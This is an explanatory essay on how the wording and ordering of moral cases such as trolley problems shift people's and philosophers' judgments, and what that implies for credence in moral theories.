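# Framing and order effects in moral intuitions, and what they mean for credence in moral theories

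## Moral intuitions as evidence, and what a framing effect is

A moral intuition is a verdict on a case or principle that seems correct to someone who hasn't inferred it from other beliefs. Moral philosophers use intuitions as evidence, so a theory gains support by fitting many of them and loses support by clashing with a firm one. Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have found that people's verdicts on moral cases depend partly on the wording of the cases and the order in which people read them. These influences are called framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found them in professional philosophers too, and later studies confirmed this, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

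Intuitions differ somewhat from considered judgments. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the experiments, describes a model in which people refine their intuitions into judgments by reasoning, although some people seem to accept their intuitions as they are. Experimenters cannot observe intuitions directly, so they infer them from people's answers to questions, usually ratings on a scale or a yes or no. Asking people for their "immediate reaction" probably does little to make those answers a more direct measure of intuition.

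Moral intuitionists hold that an intuition can justify a belief without any supporting argument, but they differ about what provides the justification. Demaree-Cotton (2014) describes three versions of the view in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* William Tolhurst requires only that the intuition strike us as true and that we have no reason to think it false. Russ Shafer-Landau requires that a reliable process produced it, and Robert Audi requires that the person has first reflected on it in certain ways. Philosophers who think that every moral belief needs support from other beliefs still have to start somewhere, and in practice they usually start with intuitions about cases.

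### How a verdict counts for or against a theory

The most familiar cases are the trolley problems, three of which are relevant here. They grew out of work by Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson.

- Switch: A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander flips a switch that diverts it onto a side track. One person is on the side track, and the trolley will kill that person instead.
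- Push: A bystander stands on a footbridge above the track, next to a hiker with a heavy backpack. If the bystander pushes the hiker off the bridge, his body will stop the trolley, and he will die while the five live.
- Drop: The hiker stands on the footbridge above a trapdoor, which the bystander can open with a switch. If the bystander opens it, the hiker falls into the trolley's path and dies, and his body stops the trolley before it reaches the five.

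According to *How Subtly Do Philosophers Analyze* (Schwitzgebel 2013), the orthodox view is that flipping the switch in Switch is permissible and pushing the hiker in Push is not.

Consequentialism is the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. In a simple version, the right act is whichever leaves the fewest people dead, so the bystander ought to push, since one death is better than five. But pushing seems wrong. If that intuition is true, the theory is false, so the more someone trusts the intuition, the less they can believe the theory. Deontological theories fit the intuition about Push better, because on these theories some acts, usually including killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. But a flat ban on killing conflicts with the common intuition about Switch, where the bystander also causes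 a death and most people find this acceptable.

The doctrine of double effect fits both verdicts. It is the principle that harming someone as a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces a traditional Catholic formulation with four conditions. The act must be good or indifferent in itself; the agent must not will the harm; the good must not come about by way of the harm; and the good must be weighty enough to make up for it. Flipping the switch meets all four. The death on the side track does nothing to save the five, who would survive just as well if the side track were empty. In Push the third condition fails, because without the hiker's body there is nothing to stop the trolley. (On traditional Catholic versions the ban on killing the innocent as a means is absolute, whereas a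 secular version may only demand a stronger justification.)

So the single verdict that pushing is wrong counts against simple consequentialism and in favour of double effect. Both inferences can be disputed. A consequentialist can reject the intuition, or can complicate the theory by counting more remote consequences, such as the fear people would feel on footbridges. Not all philosophers who reject consequentialism think double effect explains the paired verdicts, and Thomson herself came to think in 2008 that the bystander should not flip the switch.

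Drop helps to show what people are responding to in Push. Push differs from Switch in two respects: the hiker's death is a means of saving the five, and the bystander touches him. In Drop, his death is still a means, but there is no physical contact. If double effect fully explained the intuitions, people would judge Drop as harshly as Push. But in a later experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, academics rated Drop about halfway between the other two. Some of the condemnation of Push therefore seems to come from physical contact, which is irrelevant under the doctrine.

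### Credence in a moral theory

Few of these arguments are decisive, so a reasonable person may lean towards one theory without ruling out its rivals. A credence in a moral theory is a person's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the theory is true. Somebody might have credence 0.5 in some form of deontology, 0.3 in utilitarianism (the form of consequentialism on which the right act maximises total welfare) and 0.2 in everything else. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use such numbers in *Moral Uncertainty* and add that nothing they say depends on the exact values.

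They give three reasons for spreading one's credence. First, ethics is difficult, and a mistake about one consideration can change a whole view. Second, equally intelligent and well-read people disagree, perhaps because they have different moral evidence, which the three philosophers take to include intuitions. Third, people are overconfident. In research on factual questions, people who claim to be 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. We can't check moral beliefs against known answers in the same way, but it would be odd if ethics were the one subject in which people's confidence was well judged.

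Credences matter because people have to act before they have settled which moral theory is true. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but also finds the opposite view plausible. It seems that she ought to order the risotto, because it is better on one view and worse on neither, although her favourite theory permits either dish. Acting only on the favourite theory looks reckless when more is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone who has 49% credence that a certain species has moral standing and can gain a trivial benefit for a human by doing massive harm to its members.

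A common proposal is to weight what is at stake on each theory by one's credence in that theory. Suppose the bystander in Push divides their credence between utilitarianism and a deontological theory. On utilitarianism, pushing brings a net gain of four lives. Suppose, for illustration, that on the deontological theory killing the hiker is as bad as ten deaths are on the utilitarian one. With credence p in utilitarianism, the expected gain from pushing is 4p and the expected wrong is 10(1 − p). These are equal at p = 10/14, or about 0.71, so the bystander should push at a credence of 0.75 but not at 0.65. A verdict on a case could easily move a credence by 0.1, so the quality of the verdict matters in practice.

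The figure of ten is invented, and some philosophers doubt that any exchange rate between rival theories makes sense. Externalists such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman go further and hold that what someone ought to do depends on the moral truth, not on their credences about it. Even if they are right, anyone who wants to find out which theory is true needs to know how good the evidence is.

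### Framing effects and order effects

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave framing its modern sense in work on how people choose between options when the same information is described differently. A moral framing effect is a change in moral judgment caused by how a case is presented, when nothing morally relevant has changed. Psychologists often use the term only for effects of wording. Here it also covers effects of order, as it does for Demaree-Cotton and for Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the philosopher whose argument she examines.

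Petrinovich and O'Neill found that people were more likely to agree with flipping the switch in the Switch case when the text described the act as saving the five than when it described the act as killing the one. Participants knew in both versions that five would live and one would die.

An order effect is a framing effect in which the judgment of a case depends on which cases came before it. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron tested for one with a story about a used car. Nick is selling a Mazda with 40,000 miles on it. A third of the cars from its model year have a defect that makes them break down at 50,000 miles. The buyer, Kathy, asks which year was the bad one, and he lies. Participants rated how immoral this was when Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Half read the versions in that order and half in reverse. When the stranger came first, 88% rated the lie to a friend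 as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Few people would think that the order of the stories affects how wrong it is to lie to a friend.

Trolley cases show a similar effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the largest order effect in Switch. People who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly, and so more often give the two cases the same rating. Equal ratings are a problem for the doctrine of double effect, which was attractive because it explained a difference between the cases. A reader who sees Switch first may therefore come away with evidence for the doctrine that they would not have had if they had seen Push first.

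Experimenters can test for these effects with a between-subjects or a within-subjects design. In a between-subjects design, different people see different frames. One group reads the "save" wording and another the "kill" wording, and because people are assigned at random, a large enough gap between the groups is a sign that the wording made the difference. This comparison shows only the overall gap, so if the wording shifts some people one way and some the other, the shifts partly cancel out. In a within-subjects design, the same people see all the frames, so the experimenter can see which individuals change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) used this design in *Moral framing effects within subjects* to better measure the extent of the effects. But people who see both frames may remember their first answer and stick to it for consistency, which would hide an effect. Everyone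 in the Mazda study judged all the versions, but each participant met the stories in only one order, so the study is between-subjects with respect to order.

There is no longer much doubt that wording effects exist. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of moral choices. In between-subjects designs, the gap between frames was half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. After correction for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favor positive results), the gap fell to 0.22 standard deviations, which is small but still distinguishable from zero.

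### The argument from irrelevance

The worry about intuitions goes in four steps:

1. The moral status of an act does not depend on how somebody describes it to a judge, or on what the judge read beforehand.
2. People's judgments of the act do depend on these things.
3. So some of those judgments are false.
4. So moral judgments, and the intuitions they are signs of, are weaker evidence for or against a theory than they seemed.

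The third step is clever because it gets from instability to error without an agreed list of moral truths. Demaree-Cotton explains it with a reader who judges, on the "kill" wording, that turning the trolley is wrong. That reader is committed to the same verdict on the "save" wording, just as she would be if someone read her the case in a Scottish accent. But suppose she would have said "not wrong" if she had read the "save" wording first. The two verdicts contradict each other, so at least one is false, though the contradiction doesn't reveal which.

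The first step calls a factor morally irrelevant, which, as *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* concedes, is already a moral claim. The claim is fairly safe for order and accent, because almost every theory agrees on it, but it is less safe in other experiments. Some researchers have changed the agent in a story from "Jim" to "you" and counted the result as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is irrelevant, since readers know a good deal about themselves that they do not know about Jim.

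Sinnott-Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion than the fourth step. He argues that intuitions subject to framing are unreliable, and that nobody is justified in holding them unless they can infer them from something else. This is an all-or-nothing claim about justification. Someone who works with credences needs only a claim about degree, because Bayes' rule, the formula for revising credences on new evidence, allows an intuition to lose any part of its weight.

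How much weight moral intuitions lose as evidence depends on three questions. Are the shifts errors, or do people sometimes notice something real when a case follows another or is worded differently? How frequent are the errors, given that a shift in group percentages is not an error rate? And how much should credences in moral theories move as a result? A low error rate would not by itself settle the last question. Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that a frame may leave someone's verdict unchanged but alter how strongly it strikes them. A philosopher who gives more weight to stronger intuitions would then arrive at a different credence, even with the same verdict on every case.

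## Which judgments shift, and by how much

Framing effects vary widely in size. In the best-known experiment, changing the wording reversed the majority's choice, while in others it moved average ratings by a fraction of a point. Changing the order of cases can greatly shift judgments about one case and leave judgments about another unchanged. The experiments below used ordinary participants, mostly students or paid online volunteers.

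### Wording

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was likely to kill 600 people. One group read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Programs A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, yet 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second group chose C. Most participants preferred the certain outcome when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but the gamble when they were described in terms of deaths.

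Other researchers have replicated this result many times, but its bearing on morality is less clear. Participants were asked which programme they favoured, not which was morally right, and the choice depends heavily on attitudes to risk. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* leaves the disease problem out, on the suspicion that people fail to work out what the options imply. Still, someone with a settled view about gambling with lives ought to choose the same way under both descriptions.

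The "kill" and "save" wordings of Switch come from *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996), which presented a set of life-and-death dilemmas in both wordings and found that the wording strongly influenced the answers. An earlier experiment by Petrinovich and colleagues (1993) illustrates the two wordings. In the "kill" version, throwing the switch would result in the death of the one innocent person on the side track, and doing nothing would result in the death of the five. In the "save" version, throwing the switch would result in the five being saved, and doing nothing would result in the one being saved. Answers shifted in both samples, of 361 and 60 people, and *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* describes the shifts as quite large.

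Each of those sentences gives only half of the consequences and leaves the reader to infer the rest, which may explain part of the gap. The same survey cites work by Anton Kühberger, outside ethics, in which framing effects disappeared when the problems were described more fully. A philosopher who spells out everything that happens in a case may therefore be less affected by framing than a participant who reads one line about each option.

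The moral term in the question could also matter, since some researchers ask whether an act is wrong and others whether it is forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested all four terms on 740 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace. Each participant read 15 short stories, including three trolley cases, an act of incest, the theft of money from a lost wallet, and a drunk driver who ignores a stoplight. After each story, they rated their agreement with a statement of disapproval, such as "turning the train was wrong", from 1 to 9. Each participant saw only one of the four adjectives, preceded by "morally" for half of them.

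The choice of term made little difference. Average disapproval was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy", and adding "morally" lowered it by 0.19. The gaps were widest for victimless taboos such as incest and for disgusting ways of eating, but even there the choice of term did not move the average across the midpoint of the scale. It had no detectable effect on judgments of the stories about deceit and drunk driving, although the sample was large enough to detect a small one. It is also doubtful that these differences are framing effects, because "wrong" and "blameworthy" mean different things, and someone can consistently think an act wrong without putting much blame on the person who did it.

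### Pooling the wording experiments

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combines 146 experiments, the largest body of evidence on wording. The positive descriptions usually counted lives saved and the negative ones lives lost, and the options had to have the same expected value under both. The team started from 3,613 articles and kept 109, and two members had to agree on each article. The meta-analysis does not cover order effects.

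They report the size of the effect as d, the difference between the average answers under the two frames divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. Dividing by the standard deviation allows comparison between studies that used different scales. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split overall, a d of 0.50 corresponds to about 61% saying yes under one frame and 39% under the other, and a d of 0.22 to about 55% and 45%. By the same conversion, the original disease experiment had a d of about 1.2.

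The pooled estimate was d = 0.50 for between-subjects designs (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) and 0.67 for within-subjects designs. Within-subjects studies calculated d by dividing by the spread of the changes in people's answers rather than the spread of the answers themselves, so the larger figure is on a different scale and does not mean that the effect is stronger.

The individual results also varied far more than chance would explain, so McDonald and colleagues looked for moderators, meaning features of a study that make the effect larger or smaller. They did this only for the between-subjects studies because there were too few of the others.

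| Comparison | Average d | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with lives at risk / other cases | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Original disease problem / all other cases | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 / 0.53 | No |
| Students / non-students | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

They could not test for differences between men and women, because about 39% of the results came from studies that did not report how many participants were men and how many were women. They also could not test whether the effect depends on pairing a risky option with a certain one, because most of the experiments used that pairing.

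Most of these results come from the disease problem, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in moral theory. Of the 243 results in the comparison of scenarios, 116 used the original problem and 91 used modified versions, for example with a different catastrophe or number of lives. Only 36 covered anything else, including the trolley cases. The modified versions averaged 0.53 and all the cases other than the original averaged 0.46, so these 36 must average less than 0.46. Weighting every result equally gives a rough estimate of about 0.3. The pooled d of 0.50 therefore mostly reflects the disease problem, and the effect on the cases that philosophers argue over is probably weaker.

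The estimate also falls when McDonald and colleagues allow for publication bias. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If journals mostly print positive findings, the small studies with weak results go missing. In McDonald and colleagues' funnel plot, which sets each study's effect size against its precision, small studies with weak effects were scarce, and a large cluster of studies lay right along the line of statistical significance. They suspect that journals selected results that passed the threshold, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until their results did.

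They then used a method called trim and fill, which estimates how many results are missing, adds them and recalculates the average. It added 93 hypothetical results, more than a quarter of the enlarged set, and d fell to 0.22 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). This correction assumes that the gap in the plot is due to unpublished studies. It goes too far if small experiments showed larger effects for other reasons, such as stronger materials. McDonald and colleagues settle on a range of roughly a quarter to half a standard deviation.

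Publication bias is a much bigger problem for experiments that made people feel disgusted or clean before judging a moral case. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, several direct replications failed, the manipulations were often weak (a word puzzle about cleanliness, a spritz of disinfectant on the questionnaire), and the funnel plot is badly lopsided. A 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, cited by McDonald and colleagues, also found a weaker effect than many moral psychologists had claimed, so these studies should count for little.

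### Order

The same survey lists 16 results on order, and its author sees signs of publication bias there too but thinks that a real effect remains. One of these results is the Mazda experiment from Haidt and Baron's *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (1996), in which about 45 people read the stories in each order. The share who rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger was 88% in one order and 66% in the other. As Demaree-Cotton explains, participants rated each lie from 0 ("morally neutral") to −100 ("the most immoral thing a person could do"), and anyone who gave both lies the same number counted as seeing no difference. The percentages therefore measure how many people thought friendship made the lie worse, and the gap between them doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about whether lying to a buyer is wrong.

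The trolley experiments do show changes in the verdict itself. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, gave 50 people in Göttingen (average age 23) five cases in which a runaway train threatens three workers. An employee, Karl, can save them, but only in a way that kills one stranger. Three intermediate cases linked Push to Switch, so that each case differed as little as possible from the next. Half of the participants started with Push and ended with Switch, and the other half saw the cases in reverse. After each case they rated whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"), and they could not change earlier answers.

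Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, a difference of nearly one standard deviation and about twice the pooled effect of wording before any correction. When participants judged Switch first, 68% agreed with diverting the train, compared with 32% when they judged it last, so the majority view reversed. Push averaged 2.16 in both orders. The three intermediate cases averaged 1.1 to 1.3 points lower when Push came first.

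Wiegmann and colleagues also asked 100 other students to judge a single case each. The average rating was 4.45 for Switch and 1.95 for Push. The group that started with Switch gave ratings close to these throughout the sequence, so the shift away from single-case judgments occurred in the group that started with Push. The single-case judgments are not necessarily correct, however.

The answers of individual participants fit this account. Of the 25 who began with Push, 20 rejected pushing, and only three of those 20 then approved of diverting the train in Switch. Of the 25 who began with Switch, 17 approved of diverting the train, and 11 of those 17 then disapproved of pushing in Push. People tend to keep an initial disapproval when they reach the next case, but not an initial approval. The gap between the ratings of Switch and Push was 1.92 points for those who started with Switch and 0.52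 for those who started with Push, so the contrast that the doctrine of double effect is supposed to explain was nearly four times as large in one order as in the other.

This experiment was small, and all its participants came through one psychology department's laboratory, but other studies found the same pattern. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello had already found it in 2008 by simply asking whether the act was acceptable. O'Hara and colleagues also found it when they varied both the order of the trolley cases and the adjective. On the scale O'Hara and colleagues used, a higher number means more disapproval, and their figures in the table are averages over their eight wording groups.

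| Experiment | People per order | Answer | Switch first | Switch after Push | Push in the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanteri and colleagues | 31 | Share who accept | 94% | 78% | 46% and 48% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | 25 | Agreement, 1 to 6 | 4.08 | 2.68 | 2.16 and 2.16 |
| O'Hara and colleagues | About 370 | Disapproval, 1 to 9 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 and 5.5 |

In each experiment, judgments of Switch shift depending on what precedes it, while judgments of Push shift little or not at all. Low ratings for Push can't fully explain its stability, because they could still have risen after Switch. In the experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, nearly half of the participants accepted pushing, which left room for movement in both directions. The shift in Switch was modest in that study, because with 31 people in each order, the difference between 94% and 78% is about five people.

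Petrinovich and O'Neill ran the earliest of these order experiments, and their data are less clear-cut. In one version, participants judged Switch together with two medical cases, in which a doctor could save five dying patients by a procedure that would kill a healthy person. On a scale from −5 to +5, agreement with flipping the switch averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases, while ratings of the medical cases barely changed. The original statistical test did not find a significant order effect. Wiegmann and colleagues later compared the Switch ratings directly and did find one, though it only just passed the usual threshold. A second version, in which all three cases involved trolleys, gave a stronger result. Ratings shifted for Switch and for a similar case in which pressing a button makes the trolley jump onto a bridge and kill someone there, but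 not for the case of pushing a person.

Wiegmann and colleagues inferred from results like these that order affects only verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only when an act that people normally condemn comes just before. They loosened this rule after their own experiment, in which ratings of one intermediate case also dropped after Push, even though people rate that case slightly negatively on its own. It seems to be enough that a case is more acceptable than the one before it. They also suspected that the shift in their experiment was so large because they had placed intermediate cases between Push and Switch, which made each step look minor, but they did not test this by varying the similarity of the cases. They only speculated about why a condemned case lowers ratings of the next one.

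### The Loop case

Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a case that falls between Switch and Push. In Loop, as in Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track where one person is standing. But this side track rejoins the main track, and the trolley would come back and kill the five from the other side if the person's body did not stop it. The death is therefore a means of saving the five, as in Push, but the bystander only flips a switch.

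Liao and colleagues tested order effects on judgments of Loop in 2012, with three groups of about 48 people. O'Hara and colleagues used a larger sample, and judgments of Loop shifted more than those of any other case in their data. On a nine-point scale, average disapproval was 3.0 when Loop followed Switch and 4.8 when it followed Push. That shift is nearly double the one for Switch, and much larger than any effect of the choice between "wrong", "forbidden", "inappropriate" and "blameworthy" in the same experiment.

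Order also changed where Loop fell relative to Switch and Push. People who read Switch just before Loop disapproved of the two about equally (3.1 for Switch and 3.0 for Loop), while people who read Push just before Loop rated it about midway between Push (5.5) and Switch (4.1). Thomson used Loop to argue against the doctrine of double effect. If it is permissible to divert the trolley in Loop, she argued, then harming someone as a means cannot be what makes the difference between Switch and Push. On average, participants in this experiment agreed with her that Loop belongs with Switch only when they had just read Switch.

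### Everyday and legal cases

Verdicts on matters more familiar than trolley cases might be steadier. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, tested a different kind of order, that of facts within a story. They gave 37 students 64 stories about ordinary accidents and attempts to injure someone. In one, a man puts a heavy box on a high shelf above his colleague. Some versions gave last whether he expected the shelf to break, and others whether it did. Participants chose a punishment from 0 to 6. A harmful intention drew an average punishment of 3.86 when it came last and 3.74 when it came earlier, and a harmless outcome drew 1.69 when it came last and 1.86 when it came earlier. Whatever came last weighed slightly more, but the shifts are much smaller than those for Switch and Loop.

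Legal cases gave larger shifts. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five experiments with 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople in England and Wales. Three of the experiments varied the order of two cases. In one of these, 199 people took the role of a judge and decided whether a hospital patient could lawfully kill himself on the premises, as he wished, so that his organs could save two other people. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 62% granted the application, but only 39% did when it came second. As with Push in the trolley cases, acceptability ratings for the depression case stayed low in both orders.

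Troop and Lagnado's next experiment broke the pattern, because the more acceptable case was the stable one. They based it on an English case from 1884 in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. In the harsher version, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the sleeping apprentice. In the milder version, the three men draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. Participants acted as jurors and rated how reasonable the defence was, from 0 to 100. The rating for the milder version hardly depended on its position. The harsher version was rated 51.5 when it came first and 36.2 when it came second, so its rating moved away from that of the milder version. A further experiment with 300 people repeated the result. Of those who judged only the harsher version, 71% voted to convict, compared with 92% of those who had judged the milder version beforehand.

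An unacceptable case therefore does not always lower people's ratings of the acceptable case that follows it. In both the trolley and legal experiments, the large shifts were all towards severity. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* compares the effect to a ratchet, because people seem willing to make later judgments stricter but not laxer. Push is a small exception in O'Hara and colleagues' data, with disapproval 0.4 points lower when it came last. Participants had limited awareness of these effects. When Troop and Lagnado asked people in the first lifeboat experiment whether their response to one case had affected their response to the next, 61% thought it had not.

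### Separate and joint evaluation

In all the order experiments, people judged one case at a time. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, compared this with showing people two cases side by side. They ran six studies, five of them preregistered, with 719 participants in total. One case involved killing one person directly to save many, and the other involved killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save only a few.

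Participants rated the direct killing as morally worse when they evaluated the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they evaluated them jointly. The reversal appeared both when different people did the two tasks and when the same people did both. A reversal is more disturbing than a shift of a point or so on a scale because it changes which act people judge to be worse. A philosopher who wants to know whether directness or the number of lives matters more would get opposite answers from the two procedures.

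Landy and colleagues compared asking people to choose between acts, to rate them, or to complete a matching task, in which people typically supply the value that would make two options equally good. Direct killing to save many came out as the better act more often in matching than in choice or rating. People who reported more faith in their own intuitions were more susceptible to these reversals.

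## Professional philosophers and the expertise defence

Most participants in these experiments had no training in moral philosophy, but moral theories rest mainly on the intuitions of people who have that training, many of whom have known the trolley cases for years. The expertise defence holds that experiments on lay people do not count against the intuitions of trained philosophers. As Rini explains in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Kirk Ludwig compares philosophers to mathematicians, whom nobody distrusts just because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series. Ludwig and others think that training sharpens the skills needed for thought experiments, such as noticing ambiguity in a description or seeing which details matter.

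Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that the defence depends on two empirical claims, that philosophers' intuitions differ from those of lay people and that irrelevant factors influence them less. If both are true, order and wording should affect philosophers less than they affect other educated people, and ethicists least of all. The effects should also shrink when a philosopher already knows the case, has a settled opinion about it or takes time to think.

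One weakness in the comparison with mathematics is that philosophers may not get the feedback from which mathematicians and other experts learn. A mathematician can discover from a proof that her guess about a series was wrong, but Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued in 2010 that philosophical training is unlikely to provide feedback of the right kind. Jesper Ryberg similarly doubts that a philosopher, however often she has relied on intuitions, has ever seen them lead to moral answers she knew to be correct. The two sides also disagreed about who had to produce the evidence. Weinberg and colleagues wanted defenders to show that the expertise exists, while Thomas Grundmann and Timothy Williamson thought that critics of such an important practice could not rely on data about non-philosophers. Both sides accepted that only experiments on philosophers could settle the matter.

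### The first test

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with academics in other subjects and with people outside academia. The philosophers had graduate degrees in philosophy and came mostly from highly ranked departments. Everyone read three types of paired cases. The first was the trolley pair, Push and Switch. The second concerned moral luck, where two people behave identically but only one does harm, as when one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. The third contrasted actions with omissions, such as snatching away a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer him one.

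The main measure was the equivalence judgment, meaning whether someone gave both cases in a pair the same rating on a seven-point scale. In every group, people were more likely to rate Push and Switch the same when Push came first.

| Group | Equal ratings, Switch first | Equal ratings, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
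| Philosophers with a PhD and a specialisation or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The gap between the two orders was 15 points for people outside academia, 19 points for philosophers and 25 points for the ethicists, of whom there were only 91. These differences between groups are well within what chance could produce, but they run in the opposite direction from what the expertise defence predicts. The same was true of the three types of case together, where philosophers showed slightly larger order effects than the other groups.

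Near the end of their questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing one person as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. Answering "worse" endorses the doctrine of double effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first gave this answer, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The order made no such difference to non-philosophers, perhaps because many of them did not connect the abstract question with cases they had read much earlier.

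The shift was larger when two pairs of cases were both ordered to encourage the same kind of rating. Among philosophers who had read both the trolley pair and a moral luck pair in the order that encourages unequal ratings, 70% endorsed double effect, compared with 28% of those who had read both pairs in the order that encourages equal ratings. For ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%, although each of those percentages comes from only about 23 people if the four possible arrangements had equal numbers of ethicists. Every philosopher had read every case by that point in the questionnaire, so the groups differed only in the order in which they had read them.

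The change in philosophers' principles in this experiment is a more serious problem for the defence than the change in their ratings of Switch, because a philosopher whose verdict on a case wavers might still use a firm principle to correct it. Schwitzgebel interprets the result to mean that skill in philosophy consists partly in finding principles to justify verdicts after the fact, and that philosophers' verdicts depend on the same factors as everyone else's.

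One reader of his post, Jeremy Pierce, objected that this treats a respectable method as a fallacy, since many moral philosophers think that principles should be worked out from verdicts on cases. Schwitzgebel answered that someone can arrive at a true principle this way and even defend it soundly, but that the philosophers' principles had changed with a factor they themselves would reject as a reason. Pierce is right about the method, but fitting principles to verdicts carries any errors in the verdicts over into the principles.

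However, order affected philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck but not on one about actions and omissions, while the reverse was true for non-philosophers. The action and omission cases were hard to interpret because two of them showed order effects in opposite directions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found order effects they had not predicted, including an influence of the moral luck cases on views about double effect. With so many comparisons, some of the differences are likely to be flukes.

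### Familiarity, reflection and claimed expertise

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment was a better test of whether expertise reduces framing and order effects. They emailed members of philosophy and other departments in the United States, excluding departments they had contacted before. The respondents included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors who specialised in ethics and another 167 claimed competence in it.

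Each person read two trolley cases, Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. They rated each act from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"), with 4 as neutral. Schwitzgebel and Cushman kept the cases close to the famous ones so that an expert who had read one could guess the next.

They also told half of the respondents, in what they called the reflection condition, to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case, and other ways of describing it. These respondents had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the others.

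Across all respondents, Switch averaged 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Push and Drop moved less, and were rated a little less harshly when they came second (5.2 instead of 5.5 for Push, 4.3 instead of 4.8 for Drop). When Switch came first, 24% of respondents rated Push and Switch equally, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the shares were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did. Equal ratings of Push and Switch were much rarer than in 2012, but the gap between the two orders was about the same.

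The order effect was smaller among philosophers than among the other academics, but not significantly so (p = 0.08). The size of the difference can be roughly calculated from the published percentages, assuming equal numbers in each order and counting Push and Drop together. About 39% of philosophers gave equal ratings when Switch came first and 53% when it came second, a gap of 14 points, compared with about 27 points for the other academics. Training may therefore reduce the order effect by a fair amount, but it does not remove it.

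The respondents then made two choices modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In one, a disease threatened 800 people, and in the other, a nuclear meltdown threatened 600. Each person saw one choice described by how many people would be saved and the other by how many would die. On the first choice, 79% of philosophers took the risky option under the "die" wording and 32% did so under the "saved" wording. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers were somewhat less inclined to gamble overall, but the wording affected them at least as much.

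There was also an order effect. When people saw a wording second, their answers were closer to those the opposite wording received when it came first. The first answer seems to have pulled the second towards it.

Reflection did not reduce the gap between the two orders or between the "die" and "saved" wordings. It did make people more likely to distinguish between the two trolley cases, which 39% of those in the reflection condition rated equally, compared with 54% of the others. Thinking of alternative descriptions therefore does not necessarily correct for the one a reader has been given, although 15 seconds is very little compared with the months that a philosopher may spend on a paper.

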